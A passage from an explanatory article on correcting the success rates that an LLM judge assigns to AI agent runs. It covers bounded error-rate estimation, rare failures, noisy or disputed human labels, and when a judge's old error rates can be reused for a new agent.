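Without limits, the search could choose any error rates between 0 and 1. If the judge passes far more of the unlabelled runs than the labelled ones, the search might fit part of the difference by choosing error rates that make the judge implausibly lenient. Shen and colleagues therefore calculate a 75% credible interval for each error rate from the labels and search only within those intervals. For the shop's judge, $t$ would have to lie between about 0.90 and 0.97, and $f$ between about 0.10 and 0.23. More labels make the intervals narrower.

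The bounds reduce variance but can introduce some bias, because a 75% interval misses the true rate about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case of fixing each rate at a single value. If that value is wrong, adding runs doesn't remove the bias, so fixing the rates helps in small samples but hurts in large ones. For an agent that usually succeeds, a wrong true-positive rate does the most harm.

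On two datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, a modest gain that roughly 10% more labels would also bring. A second version groups the items by the judge's confidence and estimates separate rates for each group. It lowered the error by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce. Neither dataset contained agent runs. Both versions still need labels that represent the runs being scored.

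### Rare failures, disputed labels and new agents

If an agent succeeds on 95% of requests, 100 labelled runs will contain only about five failures. Even if the judge catches all five, its false-positive rate (the share of failures it passes) could be as high as 52%. This uncertainty hardly affects the corrected score, since failures are rare, but it matters a great deal if the shop wants the judge to catch them. The shop could label more of the runs that look suspicious, using the weights described earlier, or insert faults into good runs as Mohammadi did.

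These corrections also assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose a perfect judge assesses 100 runs, 60 of them successes, and the annotators mislabel 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures. They will label 41 runs as failures, including three that succeeded. The judge passes those three, so its false-positive rate appears to be 7%.

Some runs can reasonably be labelled either PASS or FAIL, such as the earlier one in which the agent lets the customer keep the kettle. People and judges may choose differently when they have to pick one label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that scored best against a single forced label per comment performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. They suggest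 letting annotators mark every answer they consider reasonable. The shop could then report its success rate from human labels as a range. If 8 of the 100 held-out runs could reasonably be given either label, and the annotators had settled on PASS for half of them, the rate would be 56% to 64%.

Reusing old labels is riskier when the agent is new. Suppose the new agent succeeds on only 30% of requests, and the judge still passes 95% of successful runs and 15% of failed ones, so it passes 39% overall. The inverted formula correctly gives 30%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels subtracts the old 3-point error and gives 36%, which is too high because the judge's average error depends on how often the agent succeeds. Lee and colleagues prefer the inverted formula for this reason. But it works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and Fiedler's biology results show that this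 assumption can fail badly.

The shop should therefore label some runs from each new agent before reusing the judge's old error rates. A quick check catches only large changes. With 40 labelled failures from the old agent and 50 from the new one, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.15 to 0.35 would usually be distinguishable from chance, but a rise to 0.25 usually wouldn't. For an agent that succeeds half the time, that smaller rise would still add 5 points to its score.
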